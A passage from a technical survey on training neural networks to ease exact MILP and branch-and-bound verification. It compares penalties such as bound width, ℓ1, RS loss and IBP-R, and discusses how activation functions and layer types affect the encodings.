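| bound width + gap | 0.0001 | 99.8 | 0.00 | 2,772 | 2.5 | 0.89 |
| | 0.001 | 64.2 | 0.00 | 25 | 0.2 | 3.75 |

The combined penalty with λ = 0.0001 is the best choice here. It cut verification time from more than half an hour to 2.5 seconds and slightly lowered the average test error. The bound-width penalty needed a λ ten times larger to reach the same time, and its test error was about twice as high.

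Tsay claims speedups of up to four orders of magnitude over networks trained without any penalty. The true ratio is unknown and could be higher, because the five-layer networks trained without a penalty hit the time limit on all three functions. On Peaks, for example, the combined penalty with λ = 0.001 gave a mean time of 0.12 seconds, at least 15,000 times faster, but it also raised the average test error almost fourfold. A three-layer Ackley network allows a cleaner comparison, because its baseline averaged 463 seconds, well under the limit. The combined penalty with λ = 0.0001 reduced that to 0.51 seconds, a factor of about 900, and roughly halved the average test error.

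A second set of networks approximates a version of Ackley with five inputs. For networks with five hidden layers of 50 neurons, the combined penalty reduced the time from more than 1,800 seconds to 0.52 seconds, while an ℓ1 penalty reduced it only to 1,042 seconds.

Both penalties lengthen training. On the five-layer networks, the bound-width penalty multiplied training time by 1.7 to 2.5, and the gap penalty by 9 to 11. For the three-layer Ackley network, the combined penalty added roughly 510 seconds of training and saved 462 seconds of solving, so it saves time overall only if the surrogate is used more than once. The bound-width penalty alone added about 65 seconds and saved 458.

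### A closed gap with every neuron unstable

With the gap penalty alone, the relaxation gap nearly disappeared, but all 125 neurons stayed unstable and the solver still explored hundreds of thousands of nodes. Tsay explains that the penalty does not stabilise neurons, so Gurobi still has many 0/1 variables to branch on.

That can't be the whole explanation, because a solver with an exact bound does not need to branch to prove anything, however many neurons are unstable. One possible reason is that the remaining gap, though it rounds to zero, was larger than the solver's tolerance. The solver must also find the best input before it can stop, and the relaxed solution may not help it do so when many of the 0/1 variables are fractional.

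Both difficulties should be smaller in robustness verification, where a gap of 0.004 matters only if the margin is about that small. The gap penalty alone might therefore be more useful for verification than it was here, but Tsay did not test it on robustness queries.

### Why RS loss did so little

RS loss barely changed the five-layer Ackley networks, leaving 122 of 125 neurons unstable and the test error unchanged. The weak gradient described earlier is a likely cause, since intervals over a whole domain become very wide in deep networks.

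The results for Ackley with five inputs fit this explanation. With five hidden layers of 50 neurons, the baseline's relaxation gap was 1,956, and every RS network timed out. With three such layers, the gap was 33, and RS loss with λ = 0.01 reduced the mean time from 1,364 to 221 seconds. Distance to stability reduced it much further, to 2.3 seconds with λ = 0.0001.

Part of the difference may come from the choice of λ. Xiao and colleagues sum RS loss over all neurons with a weight of about 0.0001, while Tsay averages it. In a network with 125 neurons, his largest λ of 0.01 therefore amounts to 0.00008 per neuron, and his smaller settings give each neuron much less weight than the original did. Distance to stability is also averaged, but it grows with the width of the bounds, whereas the tanh in RS loss never exceeds 1. A larger λ might have helped RS loss on moderately unstable neurons, though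 not on those with almost no gradient.

This result may not carry over to robustness training. The bounds around a single image are much narrower, and RS loss did stabilise many neurons in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

### Equal coefficients, unequal penalties

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 results need even more caution. These penalties sum a term for every weight and bias (2,701 in the five-layer network), while the new penalties are averages, so the same λ gives a much stronger penalty for ℓ1 and ℓ2. With λ = 0.001, ℓ1 raised the test error of the five-layer networks by a factor of 352, so it had largely stopped them from learning the functions.

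A fair comparison requires networks with similar accuracy. Tsay's experiments on the capacitated facility location problem allow such a comparison. In this problem, a company decides which facilities to open before it knows its customers' demand. The network receives the list of open facilities and predicts 50 quantiles of the later delivery cost, and the MILP chooses the facilities. Each setting has 20 random seeds. The table shows results for 75 possible facilities and networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons. For each penalty, it includes a setting that did not noticeably increase the prediction loss.

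| Penalty | λ | Unstable neurons | Relaxation gap | Time (s) | Prediction loss (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 125.0 | 3,562,052 | 1,395 | 2.47 |
| ℓ1 | 0.0001 | 105.0 | 12,883 | 1.05 | 2.33 |
| ℓ2 | 0.001 | 83.5 | 25,823 | 1.34 | 2.46 |
| distance to stability | 0.01 | 26.9 | 2,163 | 0.35 | 2.31 |
| bound width | 0.01 | 20.9 | 1,689 | 0.21 | 2.33 |
| gap | 0.0001 | 125.0 | 30,154 | 134 | 2.50 |
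| bound width + gap | 0.001 | 43.0 | 432 | 0.33 | 2.36 |

An ordinary ℓ1 penalty gave most of the speedup. It made solving about 1,300 times faster and improved the predictions. The bound-width penalty made solving another five times faster with the same loss. With 50 facilities, solving took 702 seconds without a penalty, 0.61 seconds with ℓ1 and 0.19 seconds with the bound-width penalty.

The bound-width penalty is also easier to tune, since it did not increase the loss at any of the three settings. On a three-layer network for 50 facilities, ℓ1 with λ = 0.01 gave a time of only 0.03 seconds, but the loss was ten times higher because the network had become almost constant.

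### Weaker ℓ1 penalties and dropout

Tsay's smallest ℓ1 coefficient is 0.0001, while Plate, Hahn and colleagues went down to 0.0000001 in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*. They trained 1,080 networks, with one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons, on the same three two-input functions and gave Gurobi 300 seconds per problem. They did not test ℓ2.

They also tested dropout, a common training method that switches off random neurons at each step. The network cannot rely on any single neuron, so it learns redundant ones. Their results include the number of linear regions, the parts of the input domain on which the network is a single linear function. Each region corresponds to an on/off pattern that some input can produce. For example, two neurons with pre-activations x − 0.3 and x − 0.7 have four conceivable patterns but only three regions, because the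 second cannot be on while the first is off.

The table gives bound width, regions and time as geometric means of their ratios to the values for networks trained without the method. The time ratio includes only problems that Gurobi solved both with and without the method, so it leaves out problems that Gurobi solved only with a penalty.

| Method | Problems solved, without → with | Bound width | Change in share of stable neurons (points) | Linear regions | Time |
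|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, 0.0000001 | 151 → 287 of 360 | 0.26 | +21 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| ℓ1, 0.000001 | 151 → 326 of 360 | 0.13 | +15 | 1.09 | 0.21 |
| ℓ1, 0.00001 | 151 → 352 of 360 | 0.05 | +12 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| ℓ1, 0.0001 | 151 → 358 of 360 | 0.02 | +22 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| ℓ1, 0.001 | 151 → 349 of 360 | 0.01 | +38 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| dropout, 10% | 217 → 146 of 240 | 12.8 | −20 | 4.10 | 5.8 |
| dropout, 20% | 217 → 152 of 240 | 15.4 | −21 | 3.51 | 4.8 |

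Even the weakest ℓ1 penalty nearly doubled the number of solved problems, and small coefficients kept the networks accurate. The largest coefficients reduced accuracy, especially on Ackley. Tsay's benchmark comparison may therefore start at a coefficient that is already too strong, which would make ℓ1 look worse than it would with a smaller one.

Solving time follows bound width more closely than the number of stable neurons or regions. Between the first and third rows, the gain in stable neurons fell from 21 to 12 points, but the bounds narrowed and the solver became faster. The two weakest penalties hardly changed the number of regions but made solving four to five times faster. Fewer regions may still contribute to the speedup at larger coefficients, where all three measures improve.

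Dropout had the opposite effect on every measure. Dropout is a standard way to prevent overfitting, so someone who plans to verify a network exactly should check whether less overfitting is worth the extra solving time. The dropout experiments covered only the Peaks function, and the effect could be smaller around single images.

### Narrower bounds without a tighter relaxation

*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* also describes a method for narrowing the bounds of a trained network without changing its function. The method rescales each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights in opposite directions, as in the earlier RS loss example, and chooses the factors that minimise the sum of all absolute weights and biases.

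This reduced the average bound width to 39% of its original value, but solving time fell only to 94%, and no additional neurons became stable. Rescaling changes a neuron's z, h, l and u by the same factor, so the big-M inequalities describe the same relaxation in different units. Narrower bounds help only if they also tighten the relaxation or stabilise neurons, but a training penalty on bound width can fall through rescaling alone, a weakness it shares with RS loss and distance to stability.

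Tightening the bounds with linear programs reduced the time to 57%. Rescaling first and then tightening reduced it to 47%, but that figure comes only from the 360 networks with ordinary ReLUs. The 57% also covers 720 networks whose activations have an upper limit, and tightening improved the bounds less on those. The further reduction may therefore come from the choice of networks rather than from rescaling.

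### Removing linear regions after training

Some surrogates already exist and cannot be retrained. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that simplifies such networks by removing linear regions. The method first finds neurons that are off on at least 90% of sampled inputs, lowers their biases until they are off on all the samples, and deletes them. It then merges neurons whose outputs are nearly proportional. Finally, it raises the biases of neurons that are on for at least 90% of the samples, so that these neurons no longer need 0/1 variables.

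The 90% threshold is the same as in Xiao and colleagues' ReLU pruning, but this method also estimates the average error from each change and corrects it by adjusting the next layer's biases. It skips a neuron if the necessary shift exceeds 30% of the neuron's observed range. On a small network with random weights, the three steps reduced the number of regions from 107 to 75, then 65, then 44, while the output stayed very close to the original.

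Plate and colleagues applied the method to three networks inside a model for planning aviation fuel production. The model has another 5,325 continuous and 45 binary variables. Solving took 40 to 50% less time, and the solutions were within 1% of the reference. This gain is modest next to the effect of ℓ1 during training, but the simplification takes very little time. As with retraining, anyone who verifies the simplified network also has to deploy it in place of the original.

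## Robust training designed for branch-and-bound

Tsay's gap penalty is designed to close the relaxation gap completely. Robustness verification doesn't require this, because the verifier can split the problem whenever its first bound is inconclusive. Training only has to bring that bound close enough to the true minimum for the search to finish in reasonable time.

Suppose a network's margin is 1.5 − ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), with t between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 0.5, so the network is robust. Interval arithmetic assumes both ReLUs can equal 1 together, so its lower bound is −0.5, which is too low to prove robustness. After a split at t = 0, one ReLU is zero throughout each half, and the lower bound is 0.5 on both halves. Certified training on interval bounds would keep changing this network until the bound was positive without a split, for example by shrinking its weights. Training for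 branch-and-bound could leave the network unchanged, so it may reduce accuracy less.

### Training for one bound or for any verifier

Xiao and colleagues argue that certified training ties a network to one incomplete verification method, which works poorly on networks trained in other ways. For example, two methods from 2018 were each much less effective on networks trained for the other. Their own approach, which encourages sparse weights and stable neurons, should instead help any exact verifier based on linear programs or MILPs, including future ones.

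The benefits of ReLU stability have carried over to other verifiers better than those of sparsity. RS loss, which encourages stability, helped the later verifiers that Xu and colleagues tested, though the gain varied a lot between them. Setting scattered weights to zero nearly halved solve time for a MILP verifier but barely changed a GPU verifier's time on Li and colleagues' certified networks.

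The claim about certified training is too strong. Given enough time, an exact verifier can prove anything that a valid bound proves, so switching from the bound used in training to an exact verifier loses nothing in principle. Exact verification of these networks is often fast in practice too. Tjeng and colleagues found that a MILP verifier was almost forty times faster on a network trained with a linear-programming bound than on its adversarially trained counterpart.

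But the choice of bound matters. The network trained with a semidefinite bound was the slowest to verify in the same comparison, although it was the smallest. A likely reason is that the semidefinite bound, unlike the linear-programming bound, doesn't rely on the kind of relaxation the MILP solver uses, so training with it doesn't necessarily tighten the solver's relaxation.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) write in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* that networks from certified training usually gain little from a verifier more accurate than the bound used in training, while methods such as RS loss leave more for the exact verifier to prove. The next two methods also leave more for the exact verifier.

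### COLT: attacks on relaxed layers

Balunovic and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, combined attacks and relaxations in a method called COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training). Ordinary adversarial training attacks the input image. COLT also attacks the values inside the network, and its attack may use values that no image can produce. Training proceeds in stages:

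1. Train the whole network against ordinary attacks on the input.
2. Freeze the first layer, and compute a convex set that contains every output this layer can produce from the allowed inputs.
3. Search that set for the point on which the remaining layers do worst, and train those layers on it.
4. Freeze the next layer and repeat, until few layers remain.

The convex sets are zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of line segments, and it represents some dependencies between neurons. For a single ReLU with input z in [−1, 1], it allows any output between z/2 and z/2 + ½. This parallelogram has twice the area of the triangle in the linear relaxation.

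For example, let h₁ = ReLU(t) and h₂ = ReLU(−t), with t between −1 and 1, and suppose the later layers compute the margin 0.3 − min(h₁, h₂). At least one of the two neurons is always off, so the true margin is 0.3 for every input. But the zonotope also contains the point (0.5, 0.5), which no input produces and where the margin is −0.2. A verifier with this relaxation would fail because of that point. COLT's attack can find it, and training then raises the margin there.

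Each stage also penalises unstable neurons in the next layer, adds an ℓ1 penalty, and gradually replaces the previous stage's loss with its own. The training radius is 1.05 to about 1.5 times the radius to be verified. After training, a MILP verifier supplies the final proofs.

The staged procedure is hard to tune because each stage can have its own radius, penalty weight and learning rate, and the number of stages grows with the network's depth.

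### IBP-R: attacks on larger regions

De Palma and colleagues designed IBP-R (interval bound propagation regularisation) to get similar results by training all layers at once. They reasoned that verification is easier when the network is robust by a large margin and when the relaxation represents it accurately. Their objective has one term for each of these aims. With l and u for the interval bounds of each neuron, training minimises

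κ·[loss at x′ + μ·Σ ½·max(−l, 0)·max(u, 0)] + (1 − κ)·[loss at x] + λ·(sum of absolute weights).

The perturbed image x′ comes from an eight-step attack on an enlarged region. For CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues train with an attack radius 2.1 times the verification radius when ε = 2/255, and 1.7 times when ε = 8/255. A network that resists the stronger attack should have some margin at the smaller radius, so the verifier can succeed despite a wider relaxation gap.

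The sum in the objective is the total area of the triangles in the linear relaxation. Each triangle has base −l and height u, and a stable neuron adds no area. The interval bounds cover the same enlarged region as the attack, and calculating them for the whole network takes about as much compute as running it four times.

The area contains the same product u·l as RS loss, but without the tanh. Its derivatives are −l/2 with respect to u and −u/2 with respect to l. These have the same form as the gradients of RS loss, with a constant ½ in place of the factor g that vanishes for very unstable neurons:

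| Bounds | Largest error of the relaxation | Area | Factor g in RS loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.2, 1.8] | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| [−1, 1] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| [−3.2, 3.2] | 1.6 | 5.1 | 0.00000004 |
| [−100, 0.1] | 0.1 | 5 | 0.00000006 |

RS loss hardly affects the last two neurons, while the area penalty affects them more than the others. But like RS loss, the area penalty is sensitive to a neuron's scale.

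Training starts with the ordinary loss on clean images. Over the first three quarters of training, κ rises from 0 to 1 and the radius grows from 0 to its full size. Both then stay fixed.

A variant called masking drops the area penalty for any image on which the attack succeeds. A verifier disproves robustness by finding a counterexample, so a tight relaxation does not help with an image that will remain vulnerable. However, the attack searches the enlarged region, so masking may also drop the penalty for images that are robust at the smaller radius being verified.

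### Accuracy

De Palma and colleagues trained COLT and IBP-R on the same CIFAR-10 architectures, with about 49,400 ReLUs at 2/255 and 16,600 at 8/255. They verified all the networks with the same branch-and-bound program, which uses β-CROWN for its bounds, and averaged the results over three runs. The table also includes results they took from earlier papers for RS loss and two certified methods. CROWN-IBP, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, combines interval and linear bounds.

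| ε | Method | Test accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | COLT | 78.37% | 65.66% | 61.88% |
| | IBP-R | 78.19% | 66.39% | 61.97% |
| | RS loss | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% | 59.72% | 53.97% |
| | interval bounds (2021) | 66.84% | – | 52.85% |
| 8/255 | COLT | 51.94% | 31.68% | 28.73% |
| | IBP-R | 51.43% | 31.89% | 27.87% |
| | IBP-R with masking | 52.74% | 32.78% | 27.55% |
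| | RS loss | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 54.50% | 34.26% | 30.50% |
| | interval bounds (2021) | 48.28% | – | 34.42% |

At the smaller radius, COLT and IBP-R perform equally well, and both beat the certified methods by about 8 points of verified accuracy and 7 or more points of test accuracy, although the certified networks had eight times as many parameters. IBP-R trained in 2.6 hours. The version of COLT that De Palma and colleagues rewrote to run faster took 8.5 hours, and the original took about 48 hours on the same hardware.

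At 8/255, interval-bound training achieved almost 6 points higher verified accuracy than COLT. This may be because the triangles become too large at this radius for the search to make up for them, while interval-bound training keeps even the loosest bound usable. The difference in network size also favours the certified methods here. De Palma and colleagues suspected that IBP-R would be more competitive on a larger network.

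De Palma and colleagues tuned IBP-R on the test images, as earlier work had done, but ran COLT with its published settings. This difference in tuning could easily account for gaps of a few tenths of a point. The improvement over RS loss is too large to be explained by tuning alone, but it reflects larger networks, stronger attacks in training and a newer verifier as well as the new penalty.

These results are from 2022. At 2/255, IBP-R also has about 4 points higher verified accuracy and 7 points higher test accuracy than the certified method that Han and Kim measured in 2025, but the comparison is rough because the architectures and test images differ.

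### Verification time

The higher accuracy at 2/255 comes with slow verification. De Palma and colleagues timed two IBP-R networks on the correctly classified images among the first 500 test images, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per image on one GPU. The mean verification time was 113 seconds at 2/255, and 5.7% of the images timed out. At 8/255, where the network used masking, the mean was 237 seconds and 12.6% timed out. At 113 seconds per image, verifying the correctly classified images in the full test set would take about ten days.

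A few hard images probably account for most of this time. If each timeout counts as 1,800 seconds in the mean, the images that the verifier settled took only about 11 seconds on average at 2/255 and 13 seconds at 8/255.

Balunovic and Vechev warn in the instructions for COLT's code that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days. Three days would be about 26 seconds per image. De Palma and colleagues retrained COLT's networks and verified 61.88% of images at 2/255, compared with 60.50% in the original study. They think their verification procedure is the likely reason, but part of the gain could come from the retraining.

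The order of splits matters as much for these networks as for others. Verification with an older branching rule took 216 seconds per image on the 2/255 network and timed out on 11.7% of the images. With the rule that De Palma and colleagues introduced alongside IBP-R, it took 113 seconds on the same network. Their rule scores each unstable neuron by the largest error of its relaxation, multiplied by an estimate of how strongly that error affects the margin. Getting this estimate from the bound just computed takes one backward pass through the network.

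### What the search adds after certified training

After certified training, a complete verifier has much less searching to do. In the comparison by Tjeng and colleagues, training with a linear-programming bound left less than a quarter as many unstable neurons as adversarial training, and the solver explored fewer than two nodes per image. On the IBP-R networks, the verifier averaged about 930 subproblems for each image it settled. Subproblems in one verifier aren't equivalent to nodes in another, but the difference is large enough to show that the two kinds of training rely on search to very different degrees.

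Accuracy under attack limits how much further search could add. The CROWN-IBP network for 2/255 correctly classifies 59.72% of the images under attack, and 53.97% are verified. Even a perfect verifier could therefore add at most 5.8 percentage points. At 8/255, the limit is 3.8 points.

A small remainder need not mean low verified accuracy. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, 2019) attributes the success of interval-bound training to the network adapting during training until the loose bound is strong enough. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, this training reduced the share of images without a proof to 8.05%, from 19.32% for the best earlier method. At the same radius, the RS network of Xiao and colleagues had counterexamples on 18.3% of images, so at least that share would remain unproved however long the verifier ran. Xiao and colleagues also point to interval-bound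 training combined with a MILP verifier as a way to get provably robust networks, which further weakens their contrast between the two approaches.

### Branch-and-bound during training

IBP-R prepares a network for a branch-and-bound search that runs after training. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) run part of the search during training. They train small networks, called controllers, to steer a physical system such as a drone, and aim to prove that the system always settles at its target state.

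The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which acts like a measure of energy. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If it shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step, the system must approach the target. Training learns V together with the controller so that every state x in a given box with V(x) < 1 satisfies two conditions:

- V(x′) ≤ (1 − c)·V(x), where x′ is the next state and c is a small positive constant.
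- x′ also lies in the box.

The states with V(x) < 1 form the region of attraction, from which the system provably reaches the target. A larger region is better because the guarantee covers more starting points.

The box contains every state of interest, so a single bound over all of it would be extremely loose. Cutting the whole box into tiny pieces in advance would waste effort on the easy parts. Shi and colleagues' method, CT-BaB, splits only where necessary:

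1. Cut the box into a coarse grid of between 12,000 and 58,000 smaller boxes.
2. For each small box, compute an upper bound on how badly any state in it violates the conditions, and train the networks to push that bound below zero. A second term with a small weight does the same for the worst violation that an attack can find.
3. After each epoch, halve every box whose bound is still positive. Try each input dimension, and keep the cut that gives the lowest loss.
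4. After training, pass the final boxes to α,β-CROWN, which splits the unresolved ones further until it has proved the conditions everywhere.

A network could meet the conditions trivially by making V larger than 1 almost everywhere, which would shrink the region of attraction to nothing. Another loss term prevents this by penalising states outside the region whenever too few random samples fall inside it.

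### Controller results

Shi and colleagues compare CT-BaB with the previous best method, by Yang and colleagues, which trains on individual counterexamples and computes bounds only after training. The figures come from a 2026 revision of the paper. "Partial view" means that the controller receives only sensor readings, not the true state, so the verifier must also account for errors in the estimated state. Region sizes are volumes in each system's own units, so they are comparable only within a row.

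| System | Inputs | Earlier method: time | Earlier method: region | CT-BaB: time from scratch | CT-BaB: time with training boxes | CT-BaB: region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 239 | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 505 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s | 18.3 | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 20.8 |
| Pendulum, partial view | 4 | 94 s | 6.26 | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 12.2 |
| Flat quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 3.29 | 144 s | 49 s | 54.4 |
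| Flat quadrotor, partial view | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.0000000067 | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 0.0000011 |

On the six-input quadrotor, training alone made verification about 27 times faster, and reusing the boxes made it another three times faster. On the eight-input system, the verifier did not finish within 12 hours when it started from scratch, so the 11-fold speedup depends on reusing the boxes. This task was also harder than the earlier one because the region to verify was 164 times larger.

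In eight dimensions, a 164-fold increase in volume corresponds to a region only about 1.9 times as wide in every direction. The new region still fills only about 0.1% of the box, while the pendulum's fills 88%.

Reusing the boxes also makes the distinction between training for one verifier and training for all verifiers less clear. Shi and colleagues had to modify α,β-CROWN to accept the boxes. Any verifier that splits inputs could use them after a similar change, but one that splits only neurons could not.

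These controllers also show directly how much the search adds to a single bound pass. At the end of training, one bound pass per box was enough to verify between 94.0% and more than 99.9% of the boxes, depending on the system, and α,β-CROWN proved the rest. Those remaining boxes can take a lot of search. For the eight-input quadrotor, training ended with 20 million boxes, 6% of them unresolved, and the verifier processed 2.7 billion subproblems to finish them, more than 2,000 for each unresolved box.

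Training with CT-BaB often takes longer than with the earlier method. On the six-input quadrotor, it took 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes, so the total time rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours even though the proof was much faster. On the eight-input system, the total fell from 9.0 to 2.8 hours. On both two-input systems, CT-BaB trained faster, and the total fell from 8.9 to 1.7 minutes for the pendulum and from 13.1 to 3.4 minutes for the vehicle.

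Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they have only tested systems with few inputs. The controllers are also tiny, with eight neurons in each hidden layer. Splitting inputs cannot work the same way for images, which have far too many pixels, so the researchers suggest splitting on neurons during training instead.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) present a branch-and-bound method for verifying controllers after training. It splits both the controller's neurons and the system's states, and follows the system over many steps at once. They still describe scalability as the central obstacle, because the best available solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.

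## Activation functions, layer types and network size

The methods so far take the architecture as given. The architecture determines how many nonlinear functions the verifier must handle and whether it can represent them exactly. Network size also affects how loose the bounds become and how long they take to compute.

### 0/1 variables by component

The MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues accepts any network whose parts are piecewise linear, meaning that each consists of finitely many linear pieces. A part needs 0/1 variables to record which piece applies only if it has several pieces and the bounds leave more than one possible.

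| Component | 0/1 variables, at most | When fewer are enough |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, absolute value | 1 | none if the bounds do not straddle zero |
| Hard tanh | 2 | one if the bounds contain only one of its two kinks, none if they contain neither |
| 2×2 max pooling, per output | 4 | only inputs that could be the largest count |
| Average pooling | 0 | |
| Convolution, with or without a stride | 0 | |
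| Batch normalisation at inference | 0 | |
| Residual connection | 0 | |

The count does not capture everything. A leaky or parametric ReLU needs the same variable as a plain ReLU but has a tighter relaxation, while an absolute value has a looser one. With bounds l < 0 < u, the encoding of h = |z| is

- h ≥ z
- h ≥ −z
- h ≤ z − 2l(1 − a)
- h ≤ −z + 2u·a

For h = |z|, setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = −z. Since |z| = 2·ReLU(z) − z, the largest error of the relaxation is twice that of a ReLU with the same bounds.

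Replacing two ReLUs with one absolute value can still save work. The earlier sum ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) needs two 0/1 variables, and interval arithmetic gives it the range [0, 2] when t lies between −1 and 1. Written as |t|, it needs one variable, and interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0, 1].

How easy an activation function is to verify depends heavily on how the verifier relaxes it. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* bounds an unstable absolute value from above with a horizontal line at the larger of −l and u, where l and u are the input's lower and upper bounds. With bounds [−0.2, 1.8], that line is 1.8 above the function at zero, while the sloping line from the MILP encoding is only 0.36 above it.

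Hard tanh outputs z between −1 and 1 and clips everything outside that range. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write such a clip as two nested ReLUs:

hard tanh(z) = 1 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(z + 1)).

When hard tanh is written as two nested ReLUs and its input has bounds [−0.5, 3], the inner ReLU is always on, so only the outer one needs a variable. Apart from the number of variables, hard tanh has the advantage that its output stays within [−1, 1], so wide bounds in one layer cannot make the next layer's bounds arbitrarily wide.

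Batch normalisation is linear at inference because the mean μ and standard deviation σ are then fixed. It computes γ(z − μ)/σ + β, which can be merged into the previous layer's weights and bias. Layer normalisation, a common alternative, calculates μ and σ from the current input, so it divides one varying quantity by another, which linear constraints cannot express.

A residual connection adds an earlier layer's values to a later layer's. This addition is also linear, so it adds no 0/1 variables, but interval arithmetic treats the two sets of values as independent, which can loosen the bounds. Suppose h lies in [0, 1] and the layers that the connection skips compute −0.5h. The true sum is 0.5h, with range [0, 0.5], but interval arithmetic returns [−0.5, 1]. Linear programming and symbolic bounds avoid this error, so a residual network can need these tighter but slower methods.

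### Max pooling and strided convolution

Image classifiers usually shrink the image as it passes through the layers. Max pooling does this by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 block. A strided convolution instead applies its filter only at every second position in each direction.

Tjeng and colleagues encode y = max(x₁, …, x_m) with one 0/1 variable aᵢ per input. The variables must sum to 1, and for each input,

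y ≥ xᵢ and y ≤ xᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)(u₋ᵢ − lᵢ),

where u₋ᵢ is the largest upper bound among the other inputs. Setting aᵢ = 1 forces y = xᵢ, which is possible only if xᵢ is the largest.

Suppose the four inputs of a 2×2 block have the bounds [0.2, 1], [0.1, 0.9], [0, 0.5] and [0, 0.15]. The first input is always at least 0.2, so the fourth can never be the largest, and the verifier drops it. The upper constraints for the other three are:

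- y ≤ x₁ + 0.7(1 − a₁)
- y ≤ x₂ + 0.9(1 − a₂)
- y ≤ x₃ + (1 − a₃)

The relaxation of this encoding can be very loose. At x = (0.6, 0.5, 0.25), the true maximum is 0.6, but the relaxed constraints allow y to reach 1.03 when a₁, a₂ and a₃ are about 0.38, 0.41 and 0.21. No input can be that large, but adding the constraint y ≤ 1 would only lower the 1.03 to 1.

A strided convolution on the same block might compute

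y = 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.5x₄.

This is one linear equation, so it needs no 0/1 variable and has no relaxation error. Its range is [−0.425, 0.7], so a ReLU after it would be unstable and need one 0/1 variable.

The difference grows when the network applies a ReLU before pooling. Each block then contains four ReLUs and one maximum, which together need up to eight variables. Pooling first and then applying a single ReLU reduces the total to five. The output is the same because a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. A strided convolution with its ReLU needs at most one variable.

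The first layer of the small MNIST network that Tjeng and Xiao used has 16 filters and a stride of 2, so it has 3,136 outputs and needs at most 3,136 variables. A full-resolution convolution followed by ReLUs and max pooling would produce the same number of outputs but need up to 25,088 variables. The verifier would drop many of these for stable neurons and dominated pooling inputs, but it would still have to compute bounds for four times as many ReLUs.

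This argument for strided convolutions is based on variable counts, not timings. Training could make one input dominate most blocks, and max pooling would then add little work. Four of the 25 benchmarks in the overview by Ladner and colleagues include max pooling, but they also differ from the others in size, data and activation functions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of max pooling. A verifier that supports only ReLUs can still handle max pooling, since max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Computing the maximum of four inputs this way takes three ReLUs.

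Some architectures use maxima to make verification easier. A two-level lattice network takes the minimum of each group of linear functions and then the maximum of those minima. Special-purpose algorithms can verify these networks quickly. Many general-purpose verifiers accept the same function only as an ordinary fully connected network. In the competition's benchmark, these fully connected networks have up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero, for a function of two inputs.

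### Why curved functions have no exact encoding

Sigmoid and tanh are smooth S-shaped functions, so no MILP can represent them exactly, however many 0/1 variables it has. Schwan and colleagues define a function as MILP-representable if its input–output pairs are exactly the solutions of finitely many linear constraints, which may include extra continuous and 0/1 variables.

Suppose an encoding uses linear constraints and b 0/1 variables to represent the graph of a function of one variable. Fixing all the 0/1 variables leaves ordinary linear constraints, whose solutions form a convex set, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A convex part of the graph can only be a point or a straight piece, so the whole graph consists of at most 2ᵇ such parts. Tanh and sigmoid are not straight on any interval, so no encoding of this kind can represent them exactly.

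Softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities, has the same problem, since with two inputs, one fixed at zero, it is the sigmoid. The verifier can ignore a softmax at the end of a classifier and work with the logits instead, because softmax never changes which class has the largest value. Transformers also use softmax in their middle layers, where the verifier cannot skip it.

### Piecewise-linear substitutes

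A MILP can approximate a curved function with straight pieces. Schwan and colleagues describe a general encoding that uses one 0/1 variable per piece. For tanh, a piece of width w that joins two points on the curve has an error of at most about 0.096w². Covering [−4, 4] with equal pieces therefore takes 25 pieces for an error of 0.01, or 79 for 0.001. A layer of 100 neurons would need up to 2,500 or 7,900 variables, compared with at most 100 for ReLUs.

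Verifying local robustness takes fewer pieces to approximate tanh. If a neuron's input lies in [−0.2, 0.3], only three of the 25 pieces overlap that interval. Using wider pieces far from zero, where tanh is almost flat, would also reduce the number.

A proof about the substitute does not cover the original network unless the encoding allows for the approximation error, for example by widening each piece into a band 0.01 above and below. Proofs then apply to the original network, but an apparent counterexample may be false, so the verifier is no longer complete. A network that uses hard tanh from the start avoids the approximation error because it is already piecewise linear, and it needs at most two variables per neuron. This advice is also based on counting variables, and the change could reduce accuracy.

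The same choice arises in modeling the system that a network controls. One competition benchmark, on controlling a planar quadrotor, replaces the equations of motion, which contain trigonometric functions, with a small ReLU network that approximates them, so that ReLU is the only nonlinearity. A proof then covers only the approximate model, and extending it to the real quadrotor requires a bound on the difference between the two.

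### Branch-and-bound on smooth functions

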